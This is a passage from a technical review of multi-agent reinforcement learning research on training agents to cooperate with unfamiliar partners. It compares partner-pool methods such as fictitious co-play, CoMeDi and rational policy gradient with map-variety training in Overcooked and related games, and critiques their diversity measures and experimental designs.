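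In self-play, the collective return is six times the average individual reward, so the published figures give about 581 apples on held-out maps for a one-map group and 675 for a 10,000-map group. For mixed groups, McKee and colleagues report only the newcomer's reward. The group's total would show whether the newcomer gained at the others' expense. If a 10,000-map group collected much less than 675 apples after a one-map agent replaced one of its members, the newcomer was destroying more than it took. If the total held steady or rose, the newcomer may have been eating apples that the others would have left.

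Even the total wouldn't distinguish restraint from slowness. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) use a more direct measure, called abstention, in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*. They call the last apple in a patch endangered. An agent that eats no endangered apples scores 1, and its score falls with each one it eats, and falls more for those it eats early. A slow but selfish agent would still eat the last apple on reaching it, while a restrained one would leave it.

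Collective return also doesn't show how the apples are divided among players. In the same experiments, altruistic populations collected 1,553 on average and selfish ones 588. But on an equality scale where 1 means equal shares, the altruistic populations scored only 0.29 and the selfish ones 0.90. For this kind of reason, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) describes groups by four measures: efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. An account of the HarvestPatch pairings would need similar measures, including a count of the steps players spent tagged out.

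### Measuring how differently agents behave

To study co-players, McKee and colleagues introduced expected action variation, a measure of population diversity designed to work in any game. It compares what the agents in a population do when they face the same situation. The calculation has four steps.

1. Play episodes with every population under comparison, and draw states from these episodes at random to form a common pool.
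2. Show each agent each state many times and record how often it picks each action. In the example that McKee and colleagues give, an agent sees one HarvestPatch state 100 times.
3. For each pair of agents in the population and each state, calculate the total variation distance between the two sets of frequencies $p$ and $q$, which is half the sum of the absolute differences: $\frac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|$.
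4. Average over all states and all pairs.

Suppose a population has two agents and the pool has three states.

| State | Agent 1, out of 100 | Agent 2, out of 100 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| An apple straight ahead | 100 forward | 100 forward | 0 |
| A patch on either side | 80 left, 20 right | 20 left, 80 right | 0.6 |
| Another player in the way | 100 beam | 100 turn left | 1 |

The expected action variation is the average of the last column, 0.53. Step 3 of the paper's pseudocode omits the factor of 1/2 needed for the stated range of 0 to 1, so copying it literally gives values twice as large.

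The formula doesn't quite match McKee and colleagues' description of the measure as capturing the probability that two randomly chosen agents pick different actions. Two agents that both turn left or right with equal probability pick different actions half the time, but their distance is 0 because their policies are identical. The measure reflects differences between agents and ignores the randomness they share, which is more useful here.

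Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, object that estimating each policy from sampled actions makes expected action variation less accurate. For example, two identical agents that each choose between two actions at random will differ by about 0.06 on average over 100 samples, although the true distance is 0. They propose an alternative for continuous actions, such as steering angles, calculated directly from the policies. They also argue that a good measure shouldn't grow just because a team has more members. Expected action variation meets this requirement because it averages over pairs of agents, so it rises with population size only if the agents differ more from one another.

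### Larger populations

In the second experiment, McKee and colleagues trained populations of one, two, four and eight agents on a single map, plus a population of 16 in Capture the Flag. They drew the players for each training episode at random from the population and could draw the same agent more than once. Every agent got the same number of training steps regardless of population size, so a population of eight used eight times as much experience as a single agent. Each condition had five runs, or 20 for the reward comparison in Overcooked. After training, agents from the different populations played together on the training map.

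The first number in each cell is the expected action variation. The second is the average individual reward, or the Elo rating in Capture the Flag.

| Population | HarvestPatch | Traffic Navigation | Overcooked | Capture the Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / 191.6 | 0 / 56.8 | 0 / 199.5 | 0 / 751 |
| 2 | 0.20 / 190.5 | 0.08 / 55.7 | 0.15 / 263.6 | 0.19 / 936 |
| 4 | 0.36 / 186.7 | 0.13 / 57.5 | 0.36 / 281.1 | 0.34 / 1042 |
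| 8 | 0.49 / 184.2 | 0.18 / 58.8 | 0.54 / 302.9 | 0.44 / 1123 |
| 16 | not run | not run | not run | 0.48 / 1145 |

Behaviour became more varied with population size in every game, and all four effects were highly significant, with F values from 70.5 in Traffic Navigation to 634.6 in Capture the Flag. The top row is zero by definition, because a single agent has nobody to differ from, and these zeros inflate the F values. The trend doesn't depend on them, though. In HarvestPatch, for instance, the rise from two agents to eight was also significant ($p = 1.5 \times 10^{-11}$).

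McKee and colleagues did not reward agents for being different, and they attribute the variety to random starting points and independent learning. As described earlier, Strouse and colleagues found that agents that learn together under a shared reward drift towards one style, yet the Overcooked populations here had the highest variation of the four games. These findings can both hold, because two cooks may differ in many individual steps and still divide the work in the same way.

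More varied behaviour brought higher rewards in only two of the games. In Overcooked the effect of population size was significant (F(3,76) = 5.2, p = 0.0077). The largest gain was from one agent to two, and further increases brought smaller gains. The difference between one agent and two was not significant (p = 0.10), but the differences between one and four and between one and eight were. Gains also diminished in Capture the Flag, where successive doublings of the population added 185, 106, 81 and 22 rating points.

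The way players were drawn may partly explain these diminishing gains. In Overcooked, an agent in a population of $N$ plays with a copy of itself in $1/N$ of its episodes. The share of episodes with a different partner is therefore 0 for self-play, 50 per cent for two agents, 75 per cent for four and 87.5 per cent for eight, so most of the increase comes from the first few agents added.

Self-play agents also did much worse in Overcooked with partners they had not trained with. They averaged a reward of 199.5 with this mix of partners, compared with 359.7 with their own copies in the map experiment. The comparison is rough because the runs and kitchens were not all the same. Given Gessler and colleagues' findings about unfamiliar states in Overcooked, some of the improvement in larger populations may come from practice in unusual situations rather than better coordination.

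In HarvestPatch and Traffic Navigation, population size had no detectable effect on rewards (F(3,16) = 0.06 and F(3,16) = 0.22, respectively, both p = 1.0 after correction). In HarvestPatch, agents from the largest populations behaved very differently from one another but earned the same reward as self-play agents. This is probably because each agent learned only from the apples it collected itself, so the population contained many versions of selfish play and nothing in it rewarded restraint more than greed.

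The experiment was small, however. From the published averages and standard deviations, a 95 per cent interval for the difference between populations of eight and one in HarvestPatch runs from about 58 points lower to 43 points higher, on a base of 192, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 20 per cent. Most of that uncertainty probably comes from differences between maps. All the population sizes trained on the same five maps, so comparing them map by map would have removed this source of uncertainty, but the degrees of freedom in the reported test show that it treated the 20 runs as independent. The null result also concerns only individual reward. If some agents gained by taking what others had left, the average could stay the same while the group's treatment of its patches changed.

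McKee and colleagues also trained populations of four on 1,000 maps, giving the members different built-in preferences about how rewards should be shared (discussed in a later section). The different preferences raised expected action variation in HarvestPatch from 0.30 to 0.37, while giving all four members the same preference left it at 0.30. The researchers used this result to confirm that the measure detects a known source of variety, and did not report how the preferences affected rewards.

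### One map for populations, and what a map count leaves out

The runs that varied population size used one map each, so they test only how agents do with new co-players. The runs that varied the number of maps all used self-play. The only populations that trained on many maps were the groups of four in the test of built-in preferences. Without those groups' rewards, the study can't show whether the two kinds of variety would add up, overlap or interfere. It also doesn't settle whether map variety can replace partner variety, as Jha and colleagues later claimed.

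The number of maps is also only a crude measure of variety, and how many are enough depends on what the generator varies. *Certifying cooperation* (Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts, 2026) cites single-agent work in which overfitting in one game was still visible with 16,000 training maps, and a suite of other games needed up to 10,000 to close the generalization gap. The figure of 1,000 is specific to these four games and their generators.

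Molinghen and colleagues also tested whether training on more maps helps when the task requires cooperation. Two agents on a five-by-five grid had to reach their exits past a laser. The beam kills an agent of a different colour, but an agent of the same colour can block it so that its partner can pass. A solver sorted randomly generated maps into those that the agents could finish without helping each other and those where one had to block the laser for the other. Five learning algorithms then trained on between 1 and 500 maps of one kind, for a million steps per run, and were tested on 500 new maps of the same kind.

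Where help was unnecessary, the share of new maps on which both agents got out rose from 0.08 to 0.70. Where help was necessary, that share never exceeded 0.004 for any algorithm. The generalization gap in the share of agents that reached an exit still shrank from 0.505 to 0.021 on these maps, mainly because agents got worse on their training maps. In most successes, one agent left while the other stayed behind. Training was at least 500 times shorter than in McKee and colleagues' experiments, so longer runs might do better.

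McKee and colleagues did not sort their Overcooked kitchens by whether one cook could do all the work, and a pair that mostly works side by side in an open kitchen can raise the held-out score without learning to cooperate. The gap narrowed while held-out reward rose a lot, so the agents clearly learned to cook in new kitchens. But we can't tell from the reward alone how much of it depended on the agents helping each other.

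## Experiments on how a pool of training partners is built

The agents in McKee and colleagues' populations trained together and adapted to one another. Most other researchers build a pool of partners first and then train a separate agent, usually called the cooperator, with that pool. They agree that the partners should vary but disagree about which differences are useful.

### Fictitious co-play

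Strouse and colleagues introduced the method that most later work modifies, called fictitious co-play, and tested it in Overcooked. It has four steps:

1. Train 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random seed.
2. Save three copies, or checkpoints, of each agent: one before any training, one when the agent reaches half its final reward, and one at the end. These play like a beginner, an average cook and an expert, and saving them takes no extra training.
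3. Freeze all 96 copies so that they stop learning.
4. Train the cooperator by reinforcement learning, drawing a partner at random from the pool for each episode.

Freezing the partners is important because two agents that both learn can adapt to each other and settle on a convention that only they share. With a frozen partner, the cooperator can raise its score only by adapting to what that partner does.

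Strouse and colleagues tested the cooperator with three kinds of partner from outside the pool: a human proxy network trained to copy the recorded moves of human players, self-play agents with new seeds and varied network designs, and untrained agents. With all three, the agent trained by fictitious co-play delivered more soups than agents trained by self-play, in a population that learned together, or with a model of human play. The agents were tested in the same five kitchens where they trained, so the results cover new partners but not new kitchens.

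The researchers then changed which partners were in the pool. The table gives the average number of soups delivered in 540 steps. In the last two columns, only some partners had a memory, and some had much larger networks than others.

| Test partner | Full pool | No early or middle checkpoints | Varied networks added | Varied networks, no early or middle checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
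| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Leaving out the earlier checkpoints reduced deliveries with the human proxy by more than half. The cooperator's lack of practice with partners that dawdle or put things in the wrong place is a likelier explanation than missing conventions, because 32 independent partners almost certainly include some that circle a loop in each direction. This explanation fits Gessler and colleagues' finding that failures in Overcooked come largely from unfamiliar states. However, removing the checkpoints also shrank the pool from 96 policies to 32, which may also have affected the result. The comparison in the bottom row is also biased towards the full pool, which already contains untrained agents.

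### Paying partners to be different

Fictitious co-play leaves the differences between partners to chance. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, reward them directly. Let $\bar{\pi}$ be the average policy of the pool, found by averaging the probabilities that its members give to each action. While the partners train, each receives

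$$r_t - \alpha \ln \bar{\pi}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the ordinary reward and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bonus. An action that the pool rarely takes in a given state earns a larger bonus. Over many steps this raises the entropy of the average policy.

Zhao and colleagues also ranked the partners by difficulty and drew the harder ones more often, because a cooperator that meets all partners equally often can collect most of its reward from the easy ones and neglect the rest. With three partners and the simplest setting, the hardest would appear in half the episodes, the next in a third and the easiest in a sixth.

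When paired with a human proxy, the cooperator beat fictitious co-play in all five standard kitchens, although its pool was built from five agents and fictitious co-play's from ten. Removing either the bonus or the weighted draw lowered its score.

The bonus has a weakness that follows from its definition. The entropy of the average policy splits exactly into two parts:

$$H(\bar{\pi}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(\pi_i) + \mathrm{JSD}(\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_n)$$

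The first part is the average randomness of the individual partners. The second, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much they differ from one another. If one partner always pulls the left lever and another always pulls the right, their average policy is an even split, with entropy $\ln 2$. Two partners that each toss a coin have the same average policy, and so the same entropy and the same bonus, but the divergence between them is zero and the cooperator learns nothing by watching them.

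Zhao and colleagues' measurements suggest that this can happen. At the two largest of the eight weights they tried, the entropy of their pool in the Counter Circuit kitchen was 1.791. The maximum with six actions is $\ln 6$, or 1.792. Five partners that each committed to a single action could reach only $\ln 5$, or 1.609, so some of the entropy must have come from partners acting randomly, and they may have barely cooked.

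### Low cross-play as a target

Measures based on actions can also count differences that don't matter, such as two routes to the same pot. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) therefore treat two conventions as different if an agent following one earns low reward when paired with an agent following the other.

Their method, CoMeDi, adds conventions one at a time. To train a new policy $\pi$, it finds the existing policy $\pi^*$ that works best with it, and then maximises

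$$J(\pi, \pi) - \alpha J(\pi, \pi^*) + \beta J_M(\pi, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the self-play score and the second penalises cross-play. The third, explained below, is a safeguard.

A small game shows the effect of the cross-play penalty. Two players each move left or right several times without seeing the other's moves. Many conventions that are compatible with each other lead to one reward, S, and a single convention that is incompatible with them leads to another, G. A method that rewards different actions tends to fill its pool with variants of the S convention. Once the pool contains one S variant, the cross-play penalty cancels the reward for adding another, and the second policy reliably went to G.

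However, an agent can reduce its cross-play score without finding a new convention. Sarkar and colleagues describe a signal they call a handshake, in which a cook begins by putting a plate in an odd place. A partner from its own training run picks the plate up, and the two cook normally. If the plate stays where it is, the partner must be a stranger, and the cook does nothing useful for the rest of the game.

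Their safeguard, mixed-play, begins an episode with a random mixture of self-play and cross-play moves, then switches without notice to self-play. Only the moves after the switch count towards the score $J_M$. Strange situations often come before a stretch that rewards cooperation, so an agent can no longer reliably identify a stranger by an abandoned plate.

They tested this on a line of five positions, where two players move at the same time and score for landing on the same position. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. They first trained one convention, which suited a hand-written player that preferred to go right, and then trained a second with different weights on mixed-play.

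| Mixed-play weight $\beta$ | Self-play score | Cross-play with first convention | Games with a step off the line | Score with a hand-written left-preferring player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 1.128 |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 1.272 |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 1.384 |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 1.232 |

Without mixed-play, the second policy had the lowest cross-play score, and so looked the most different, but it was the worst partner for the left-preferring player. At the highest mixed-play weight, the method overcorrected, and the second policy scored perfectly with the first in 24 per cent of games. A weight of 0.5 worked best, giving the second policy a perfect self-play score and making it the best partner for the left-preferring player. In Overcooked, an agent trained on CoMeDi's pool outscored a self-play agent in a trial with 25 people.

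### Partners that learn to sabotage

Hiding the partner's identity doesn't remove every reason to sabotage. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a one-move game. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and both receive the number in that cell.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
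| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Two natural conventions are A with C and B with E. Each pair scores 1 together and 0 when the pairs mix. If the column player in the first pair switches from C to D, that pair's score falls by 0.1, and this player's score with the row player from the second pair falls from 0 to −1. When training penalizes the cross-play score with weight $\lambda$, the switch improves the objective whenever $\lambda$ exceeds 0.1, and Lauffer and colleagues use 0.25 in their experiments. But D is worse than C whatever the row player does, so no sensible partner would choose it. Mixed-play has no observations to disguise here, because players observe nothing before moving.

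Lauffer and colleagues also require every policy in the pool to be the best reply to at least one policy that a partner could play. This rules out D. To enforce the condition in larger games, their method, rational policy gradient, gives each agent a training partner called a manipulator. The agent learns mainly to score well with its manipulator, so throwing points away never helps it. The manipulator learns to make the agents incompatible with one another, but only by influencing how its agent learns. At each update, the method calculates how the manipulator's behaviour would change the agent's next steps of learning, and adjusts that behaviour accordingly. The manipulators are not needed after training.

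In the Cramped Room kitchen, agents trained by plain minimisation of cross-play scored 240 with their own partners and 1.25 with others. CoMeDi agents scored 220 and 2. A soup is worth 20 points, so the CoMeDi agents delivered about 11 soups per game with their own partners, one fewer than the plain minimisation agents, and about one soup every ten games with others. Videos showed agents from both methods standing in front of the plate dispenser so that the other cook couldn't finish a dish. Agents trained with rational policy gradient scored 240 in both tests.

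Lauffer and colleagues infer that Cramped Room has very little real diversity, but another of their experiments shows that reasonable conventions can clash there. They trained a partner to expose weaknesses in a fixed self-play agent, again under the best-reply condition, and the pair scored 4.6 in this kitchen. The self-play agent expected both cooks to circulate clockwise, and the new partner went anticlockwise. A cooperator may still easily learn to handle both conventions.

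Policies trained with the new method also worked with a wider range of partners. In Forced Coordination, they played almost perfectly with any partner when they were the cook who receives the onions, while self-play agents often scored close to zero with partners from outside their own group. The advantage was smaller in a coin-collecting game where players couldn't see each other's position. The diversity-trained agent and a self-play agent both scored 0.98 in training, but when paired with the most damaging reasonable partners a search could find, they scored 0.25 and 0.16 respectively. An agent trained directly against such partners still scored 0.84. Variety seems to have helped mostly where the agent could watch its partner and adjust.

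The method takes about three times as long as ordinary cross-play minimisation and needs large batches of experience to learn stably. Lauffer and colleagues also have no proof that their agents become true best replies.

Partners can be poor for training even when they don't sabotage. In *Diversity Is Not All You Need* (2024), Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul argue that a generalist, an agent meant to cooperate with anyone, needs to train with partners that are specialists as well as diverse. A specialist commits to one way of playing, such as always pulling the left lever, so a partner that chooses levers by coin toss is not a specialist. They found that minimising cross-play produces diverse specialists, but that these are overfitted to their own training. Extracting the specialised behaviour into new partners without the overfitting gave more robust generalists. *ConventionPlay*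 (2026) uses a related idea, training an agent with partners of limited ability so that it has to find out which approaches each one can support.

### Partners made from noise or from a model

Yan, Guo and colleagues dispensed with the pool altogether in 2023. Their method, E3T, pairs the learning agent with a noisy copy of itself. As *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) sets out, the partner's policy is

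$$\pi_p = \epsilon\, \pi_r + (1 - \epsilon)\, \pi_e$$

where $\pi_e$ is the agent's current policy, $\pi_r$ is a random one and $\epsilon$ is the share of randomness. A second network reads the partner's recent actions and predicts the next one, and the agent uses this prediction when it chooses its own move. Training happens in one stage, with no partners to prepare.

The noise does little to teach new conventions. In the ten-lever game with $\epsilon = 0.5$, the noisy copy pulls the agreed lever with probability 0.55 and each of the others with probability 0.05. The agent's best reply is still the agreed lever, and it still scores 0.1 on average with a stranger. The noise does give the agent practice in recovering from a partner's mistakes, which may be most of what it needs in Overcooked, as the checkpoint experiment suggests. In a later comparison over several kitchens, *Adaptively Coordinating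 with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) reports that E3T beat every other method tested except TALENTS, which the paper introduces.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, keep the pool but use it to produce further partners. Their method, GAMMA, works in three stages:

1. Record games played by the agents in an existing pool, or by people.
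2. Train a variational autoencoder on the recordings. One half of this network compresses a player's behaviour in a game into a short list of numbers. The other half takes those numbers and the player's history so far, and predicts the player's next action.
3. For each training episode, draw a new list of numbers at random and let the second half of the network act as the cooperator's partner.

The random draws can fall between the recorded players, so a pool of eight agents can yield an unlimited number of partners. Liang and colleagues trained cooperators on pools made by fictitious co-play, the entropy bonus and CoMeDi. Adding the generative model raised scores with a human proxy for all three pools, most of all in the most complicated kitchens. Scores also rose with people. In a new kitchen that offers both onion and tomato soup, the cooperator from the entropy-bonus pool went from 64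 points to 88.

The generative model can't supply a strategy that the recordings lack. CoMeDi's pool for that kitchen contained no agent that used tomatoes, so the partners generated from it didn't use them either. Liang and colleagues explain that an onion cook and a tomato cook working together can ruin a soup beyond repair, an outcome CoMeDi's training discourages. The missing strategy is plausibly a side effect of mixed-play, which is meant to guard against false differences between policies. Mixed-play rewards a policy for recovering from a mixed-up situation, and no recovery is possible here, so it may have excluded a policy that was really different.

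Generated partners can also limit sabotage. An adversary that can behave in any way will learn to wreck the game, and regret-driven teammate generation, an open-ended training method, has the same problem. Lauffer and colleagues report that Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) restrict the adversary's search to partners that a generative model can produce. The adversary then looks among these plausible players for the ones a cooperator handles worst.

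### Whether measured diversity predicts transfer

Each of these methods raises some measure of variety, and their designers usually assume that a higher value means a better cooperator. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* describes such measures as heuristic and says it is unclear whether raising them makes agents more robust. In *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (2022), a rival method produced partners that differed only superficially in a game where teammates must reach a rewarded location. Learners scored higher with unfamiliar teammates when their training pools included partners heading for each of the rewarded locations.

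Zhang and colleagues provide a direct comparison. Their method, cross-environment co-play, follows the steps of fictitious co-play but trains both the partners and the cooperator on generated kitchens. They measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence within pools of eight agents in the five standard kitchens, as well as the divergence of the most similar pair.

| Pool | Average divergence over five kitchens | Most similar pair in any kitchen |
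|---|---|---|
| Cross-environment co-play | 0.299 | 0.089 |
| Fictitious co-play | 0.309 | 0.067 |
| Maximum entropy population | 0.336 | 0.005 |
| CoMeDi | 0.429 | 0.079 |

CoMeDi's pool was the most varied and the cross-environment pool the least. Yet of the four cooperators, the one produced by the cross-environment pool had the highest average cross-play score over the five kitchens, although it had never trained in them and the other three had.

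Zhang and colleagues note that their pool does slightly better on the second measure. But each of those figures is the lowest value found in any kitchen, so it depends on a single kitchen. If we average the most similar pairs over the five kitchens instead, CoMeDi does better, at 0.134 against 0.118. The second measure is more useful for judging the entropy bonus. In Forced Coordination, two of the eight agents trained with the bonus were almost identical, and the pool as a whole varied less than a pool from fictitious co-play, which has no bonus. Partners that collect the bonus by acting randomly would produce this pattern.

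The mismatch between divergence and performance suggests, but can't show, that diversity is unimportant, because the methods differ in much more than their partners. The cross-environment cooperator trained on a huge range of kitchens, which could improve its play with strangers for the reasons Jha and colleagues give. It also had to predict the next state of the game, and removing that task clearly lowered its cross-play scores. Part of its lead therefore comes from its own design rather than its training partners.

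The divergence figures also have problems. Zhang and colleagues measured each pool on states from its own games, so a pool can look varied because its agents reach unusual states. McKee and colleagues instead drew a common set of states for all populations. The count of eight agents per pool also appears to leave out the earlier checkpoints, which made the largest difference in Strouse and colleagues' experiment. A high divergence for CoMeDi may partly reflect the obstruction that Lauffer and colleagues filmed.

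A fair test would train the same cooperator, in the same kitchens and for the same number of steps, on pools that differ only in variety. *PopGen* (2026) comes close. Every pool in its Overcooked experiment has eight places, filled by copying a smaller number of distinct partners, so a pool with one distinct partner contains eight copies of it. With the rest of the training unchanged, performance with new partners improved as the number of distinct partners grew, and adding the fourth raised it by 34 per cent. But all the pools came from a single method, so the experiment doesn't show whether a divergence of 0.43 from one method helps more than 0.30 from another.

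## Experiments comparing many maps with many partners

Training a pool of partners takes a lot of compute, and researchers usually train a new pool for each kitchen. Jha and colleagues asked whether an agent could learn to work with unfamiliar partners without a pool, by playing with a copy of itself in a different kitchen every episode. They call the method cross-environment cooperation.

### One partner and many maps

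Cross-environment cooperation maximises the objective given earlier, the average score of two copies of the agent over generated maps. Training with a partner pool $P$ instead keeps the map $m$ fixed and averages over partners:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_p \sim P}\left[S(\pi_p, \pi, m)\right]$$

Here $S(\pi_p, \pi, m)$ is the score when agent $\pi$ plays with partner $\pi_p$. The pool also requires more training, because every partner in it must be trained before the cooperator can start.

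Jha and colleagues' method depends on memory. Their agents use a recurrent network, which carries information from earlier steps of an episode to later ones, so an agent can take account of what its partner has been doing. Without this memory, agents failed to learn Overcooked, and in a much simpler game they did not reach a positive score in 300 million steps.

### The Dual Destination game

That simpler game, Dual Destination, takes place on an open five-by-five grid. Both agents lose 1 point on every step and gain 3 points on each step they spend on different goal cells. In the fixed version, the two goals are equally far from both agents, so the layout doesn't determine which agent should go to which goal.

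Perfect partners lose 3 points in the three steps they need to reach the goals, then gain 2 points on each of the other 97 steps. They score 191 out of a conceivable 200 points, or 0.955 on the scale that Jha and colleagues use. Jha and colleagues' many-map agents trained with randomly placed goals and starting cells, never on the fixed grid. When paired on that grid with partners from other training runs, they scored 0.931, with a standard error of 0.013. They fell short of perfect partners by about 5 of the 200 points. Each step of delay loses 3 points, so these pairs took on average less than two steps longer to settle.

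A private rule such as "red goes up" would have failed with about half of the strangers on this grid, so the agents must have been responding to each other. Varied maps therefore did more here than the formal argument guarantees.

Jha and colleagues then made the game harder in two ways. In one version, each agent saw only the three-by-three block of cells around it. In the other, there were two green and two pink goals, and agents scored by standing on different goals of the same colour. All scores below are for pairs of agents from separate training runs.

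| Version of the game | Self-play on many grids | Partner pool on one grid | Self-play on one grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted view | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| Two colours, fixed grid | 0.404 | 0.251 | 0.083 |
| Two colours, new grids | 0.446 | 0.005 | 0.004 |

The paper describes the restricted-view test as using new grids, but the pool's score of 0.61 suggests that the test used the pool's training grid, because pools failed on new grids in the other versions.

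The many-map agents scored higher in every comparison, but adding the second colour cut their score by more than half. One possible reason is that a rule such as "prefer green" works on every grid, so moving the goals around does not discourage it. If half of the runs settled on green and half on pink, about half of the pairs would disagree. Jha and colleagues conclude only that the effect of task complexity needs more study.

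### Overcooked with generated kitchens

To test the idea on a larger scale, Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that builds a kitchen in six steps:

1. Choose one of the five standard kitchens at random and strip it down to its walls and floor.
2. Put an onion pile, a plate pile, a pot and a delivery counter on walls that a cook can reach.
3. Put a second one of each on any free wall.
4. Place the two cooks, in opposite halves if the walls divide the kitchen.
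5. Turn the kitchen by 90 degrees in half of the cases, and pad it with walls to nine by nine cells.
6. Start again if all the equipment stands exactly where it does in a held-out kitchen.

The generator can produce about $1.16 \times 10^{17}$ kitchens, and two cooks can make soup in all of them. Every agent trained for 3 billion steps, with six random seeds per method. The comparison methods were plain self-play, fictitious co-play and E3T, which trains an agent with a noisy copy of itself. These methods trained separately in each standard kitchen, so they had 3 billion steps of training in every kitchen where they were tested, while the many-map agents had no training in those kitchens.

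The many-map agents still had the highest average cross-play score over the five standard kitchens, 130.51 points, or about six and a half soups. The researchers also generated 100 kitchens that no agent had trained in. The single-map methods, including those that trained with varied partners, scored zero in all 100, and the many-map agents easily outscored them ($p < 0.0001$).

High cross-play scores can be misleading if every run of a method settles on the same convention, so Jha and colleagues also paired agents trained by different methods. In these pairings, the many-map agents did only about as well as agents trained with partner pools, which they had outscored in ordinary cross-play. The researchers then treated the table of scores as a game in which each player chooses a training method, and calculated which methods would spread as players gradually switched to higher-scoring ones.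 Players drifted towards cross-environment cooperation or a fine-tuned version of it. This result is less informative than it looks, because a method can spread in such a game mainly by scoring well when paired with itself.

In records of where agents walked in Counter Circuit, one self-play agent always went clockwise and left more of the work to the upper cook. Another went anticlockwise with the lower cook doing more, and the two struggled when paired. A many-map agent spent most of its time near both pots, both onion piles and the counter for finished soups, and it worked with either of them. This is only one example, and it doesn't hold for all many-map agents, since Zhang and colleagues later found that those from different runs circle Coordination Ring in different directions.

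The agents' scores with new partners were still rising after 3 billion steps, most slowly in Counter Circuit, so these results are a lower limit on what the method can do.

### Fine-tuning and noisy partners

Jha and colleagues also combined general training with practice in a particular kitchen. They trained five copies of a many-map agent for another 100 million steps of self-play each, about 3 per cent more training, with each copy in one standard kitchen. Cross-play in those kitchens improved, and the fine-tuned agents beat both self-play and fictitious co-play there ($p < 0.01$). But on the 100 generated kitchens they did worse than before, averaging 41.73 points.

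Self-play in one kitchen improved play with strangers, which is slightly surprising because this kind of training produces private conventions. The agents may have started this training with fairly compatible habits, and Jha and colleagues lowered the learning rate, which would have helped preserve those habits.

Jha and colleagues also varied the partners by training agents on generated kitchens with E3T's noisy partner, which acted at random half of the time. The average cross-play score in the standard kitchens fell from 130.51 to 28.21, the lowest of any method they tested. On the 100 generated kitchens, the same agents scored 58.13, better than the fine-tuned agents but equivalent to fewer than three soups per game.

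Jha and colleagues blame the extra randomness in training, and suggest that the agents needed larger networks and more time. The training curves are consistent with this, since agents with a noisy partner earned about half as much as those without. But the curves are weak evidence, because a partner that moves at random half of the time will deliver fewer soups however good the learner is. The low cross-play score is stronger evidence, because neither cook acted under the added noise in those tests.

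This experiment provides little evidence on whether varied maps and varied partners can be combined. A noisy copy keeps the learner's own conventions, so no agent in the experiment practised with a partner that had learned a different way of dividing the work.

### Cross-environment co-play

Zhang and colleagues supplied such partners. Their method, cross-environment co-play, is fictitious co-play with generated kitchens in both stages, first for the partners and then for the cooperator. The cooperator's objective therefore averages over the generator's distribution of maps, $\mathcal{M}$, and over the pool $P$ at once:

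$$\mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M},\ \pi_p \sim P}\left[S(\pi_p, \pi, m)\right]$$

The Overcooked pool contained six agents, with copies of each from early, middle and late in training, and Zhang and colleagues kept two more agents for testing. Each agent trained for 3 billion steps, so the pool used 18 billion steps before the cooperator began training, whereas cross-environment cooperation needs 3 billion in total.

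The cooperator also has a second job. Its recurrent network summarises the episode so far as a list of numbers $z$, and it has to predict the next state of the game from $z$ and its own next action. The full objective subtracts a penalty for bad predictions:

$$J - \lambda L_{\text{pred}}$$

Here $J$ is the average score above, $L_{\text{pred}}$ measures the prediction error and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The next state depends on what the partner does, so a network can predict that state well only if $z$ contains information about the partner as well as the kitchen.

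In Zhang and colleagues' foraging game, where both agents have to stand on the same one of two goals, all the methods did well with familiar partners and goal positions. Agents trained on fixed goals with self-play or fictitious co-play failed whenever the goals moved. When both the partner and the positions were new, cross-environment cooperation earned about half as much as cross-environment co-play.

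This is very different from Dual Destination, where the same kind of training came within a few per cent of perfect play with strangers. The two games are similar in size, but in Dual Destination an agent can wait to see which goal its partner approaches and take the other one. The foraging game, like the two-colour version of Dual Destination, requires both agents to agree on one of two equally good options. Agents trained with map variety alone lost about half of the score in both games that require this agreement. Two toy games can't establish a rule, but they suggest that the result depends on the kind of coordination a task needs.

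In Overcooked, the cooperator did best in cross-play in both the five standard kitchens and 100 new generated ones. In the generated kitchens, it beat cross-environment cooperation, and the single-map methods failed again.

The drop in the cooperator's cross-play score without the prediction task, mentioned earlier, shows that prediction matters. It doesn't show how much the partner pool adds without prediction, which depends on whether the cooperator without prediction still beats plain cross-environment cooperation. Zhang and colleagues also did not train a self-play agent on varied kitchens with the prediction task added. The comparison with cross-environment cooperation is also uneven because the numbers of training steps differ greatly.

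There is better evidence that the cooperator adapts to its partner. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from $z$ whether the partner was an early, middle or late copy. Its accuracy was above chance and rose during the episode. The same classifier did not work on the network of an agent that was trained by cross-environment cooperation and had only played with itself.

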